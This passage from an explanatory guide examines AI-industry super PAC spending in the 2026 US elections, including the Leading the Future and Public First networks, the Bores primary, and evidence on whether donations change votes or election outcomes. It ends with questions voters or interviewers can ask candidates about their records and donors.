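Donors may also influence what a politician does after the election. Two networks of political committees were at the center of the campaign spending fight over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, whose parent is the nonprofit Public First Action, started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards.

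| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million together; OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, which may not go to elections |
| Money raised | $80.8 million in the network's committees | More than $80 million by the end of June |
| Money spent on races | $37.6 million | $20 million by the end of June |
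| Bores race | $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The first network's totals come from Citation Needed's online tracker, *Leading the Future*. Public First Action doesn't publish a list of donors, and its total is its own announced figure, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on such spending, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and leading individuals. That figure is higher partly because it includes gifts to nonprofits.

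The Brockmans had been expected to give $50 million. Stan (2026) recounts in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that they dropped the second half. The first $25 million had already gone to the network. OpenAI has stated that no outside political group speaks for it.

In July, Anthropic (2026) announced its second $20 million gift to Public First Action and wrote that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. Even with that restriction, the gifts could leave the group with more money for campaigns. If a group already planned to spend $40 million on public education, a $40 million gift for education frees the same amount for campaigns, provided its other donors allow it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to Public First Action's network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

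Both networks say they want rules. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposes state laws. Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, said companies can't release powerful models "with no government concern." Yet CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) quotes Carson as accepting that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. Anthropic said in its February 2026 announcement that Congress must first enact stronger safeguards. A candidate backed by either network can truthfully claim to support guardrails, so the interviewer has to ask which state laws they would keep.

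### The race that Alex Bores lost

The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Bores, one of the candidates, had helped write the state's RAISE Act. CNBC reports that Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stronger version than the one the governor signed, although the group supported the final law.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator who had also sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data center construction. Leading the Future may have wanted to make an example of Bores, and his loss did that, but its spending probably won't get it a representative who resists AI regulation.

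The network's attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both men have an interest in saying this, and Public First's $15 million must have helped Bores too. But he lost even though almost twice as much network money was spent for him as against him, so the race is poor evidence that the bigger spender wins.

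### Three claims about money

People who say that AI money corrupts politics may mean that donors buy votes in Congress, help elect candidates who already agree with them, or frighten other politicians into silence. A donor could do any one of these without the others.

The evidence that campaign contributions change how members of Congress vote is weak. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of the question. About three-quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. Those studies mostly covered contributions of a few thousand dollars, so their results may not apply to a super PAC that can spend $8 million on one race. Contributions may, however, help donors get access. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that members of Congress and senior staff were three to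 four times as likely to attend a meeting if they knew the visitors were donors.

Lawmakers have cast hardly any votes on AI, but supporters of the claim can point to cryptocurrency. CNBC notes that an industry super PAC, Fairshake, spent $200 million on the 2024 elections and that Congress later passed a major law the industry wanted. That fits the claim, but the law could also have passed because the money elected friends of the industry or scared its critics.

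There is better evidence that donors help elect candidates who already agree with them than that they change legislators' votes. Fox News reported that Leading the Future was entering Republican primaries in three safe districts, where the winner would very likely go to Congress. In Texas, the network spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober that called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. A donor can get a friendlier Congress this way even if the legislators it supports are sincere and never change a vote for it.

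It is harder to show that the money changed who won. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, but a group can achieve that record by backing favorites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was favored and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, a success rate of 91%. If Fairshake had spent nothing and its side had won the same 74 races and half the competitive ones, the rate would have been 90%.

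The AI networks did no better when they took risks. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay in a competitive general election. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline," Stan reports. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge.

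The third claim can be true even if the money wins no elections, as long as politicians believe it might. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes White's view that the groups mainly want to send "a message to other candidates" who are considering taking a side. White also thinks much of the crypto industry's influence came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and that the industry's losses in November have reduced that fear.

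Some politicians, such as Fiefia and Lasher, were not deterred, but a legislator who quietly dropped a bill to avoid an $8 million attack would leave no public record. Researchers could look for such cases indirectly by comparing what legislators said about AI before August 2025 with what the same people said after Leading the Future started. Politicians proposed many more AI rules in 2026 than before, which so far suggests that deterrence was not widespread, though it could still have made some of those proposals weaker.

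If donors mainly choose candidates who already agree with them, a donation is a clue to what the candidate already believed. That clue is still useful to voters, particularly when the candidate's public answers are vague.

### Two questions about record and money

"What have you done about AI that cost you the support of someone you needed?"

An officeholder should be able to name the action, such as a vote or a bill, and who objected. Fiefia could have named his transparency bill and the White House. Candidates who have never held office can describe something from another job, such as refusing to buy software their employer wanted. "I've always stood up to special interests" doesn't name an action. "Nothing yet" is an honest answer for a newcomer, and the interviewer can then ask which supporter they expect to disappoint first.

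"Name an AI policy on which you disagree with a donor or a group that is spending money to help you. How would you vote on it?"

A candidate backed by Leading the Future might say that New York should keep its three-day deadline for reporting incidents even if Congress sets a longer one. A candidate backed by Public First might oppose the limits that the group favors on selling chips abroad. A candidate with no AI donors can answer about a local developer or a labor union that wants data center jobs.

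"Nobody tells me how to vote" addresses only the first of the three claims about money. Some candidates will sincerely agree with their donors on everything about AI. They can support that by pointing to a statement they made before they received the money, with a date voters can check.
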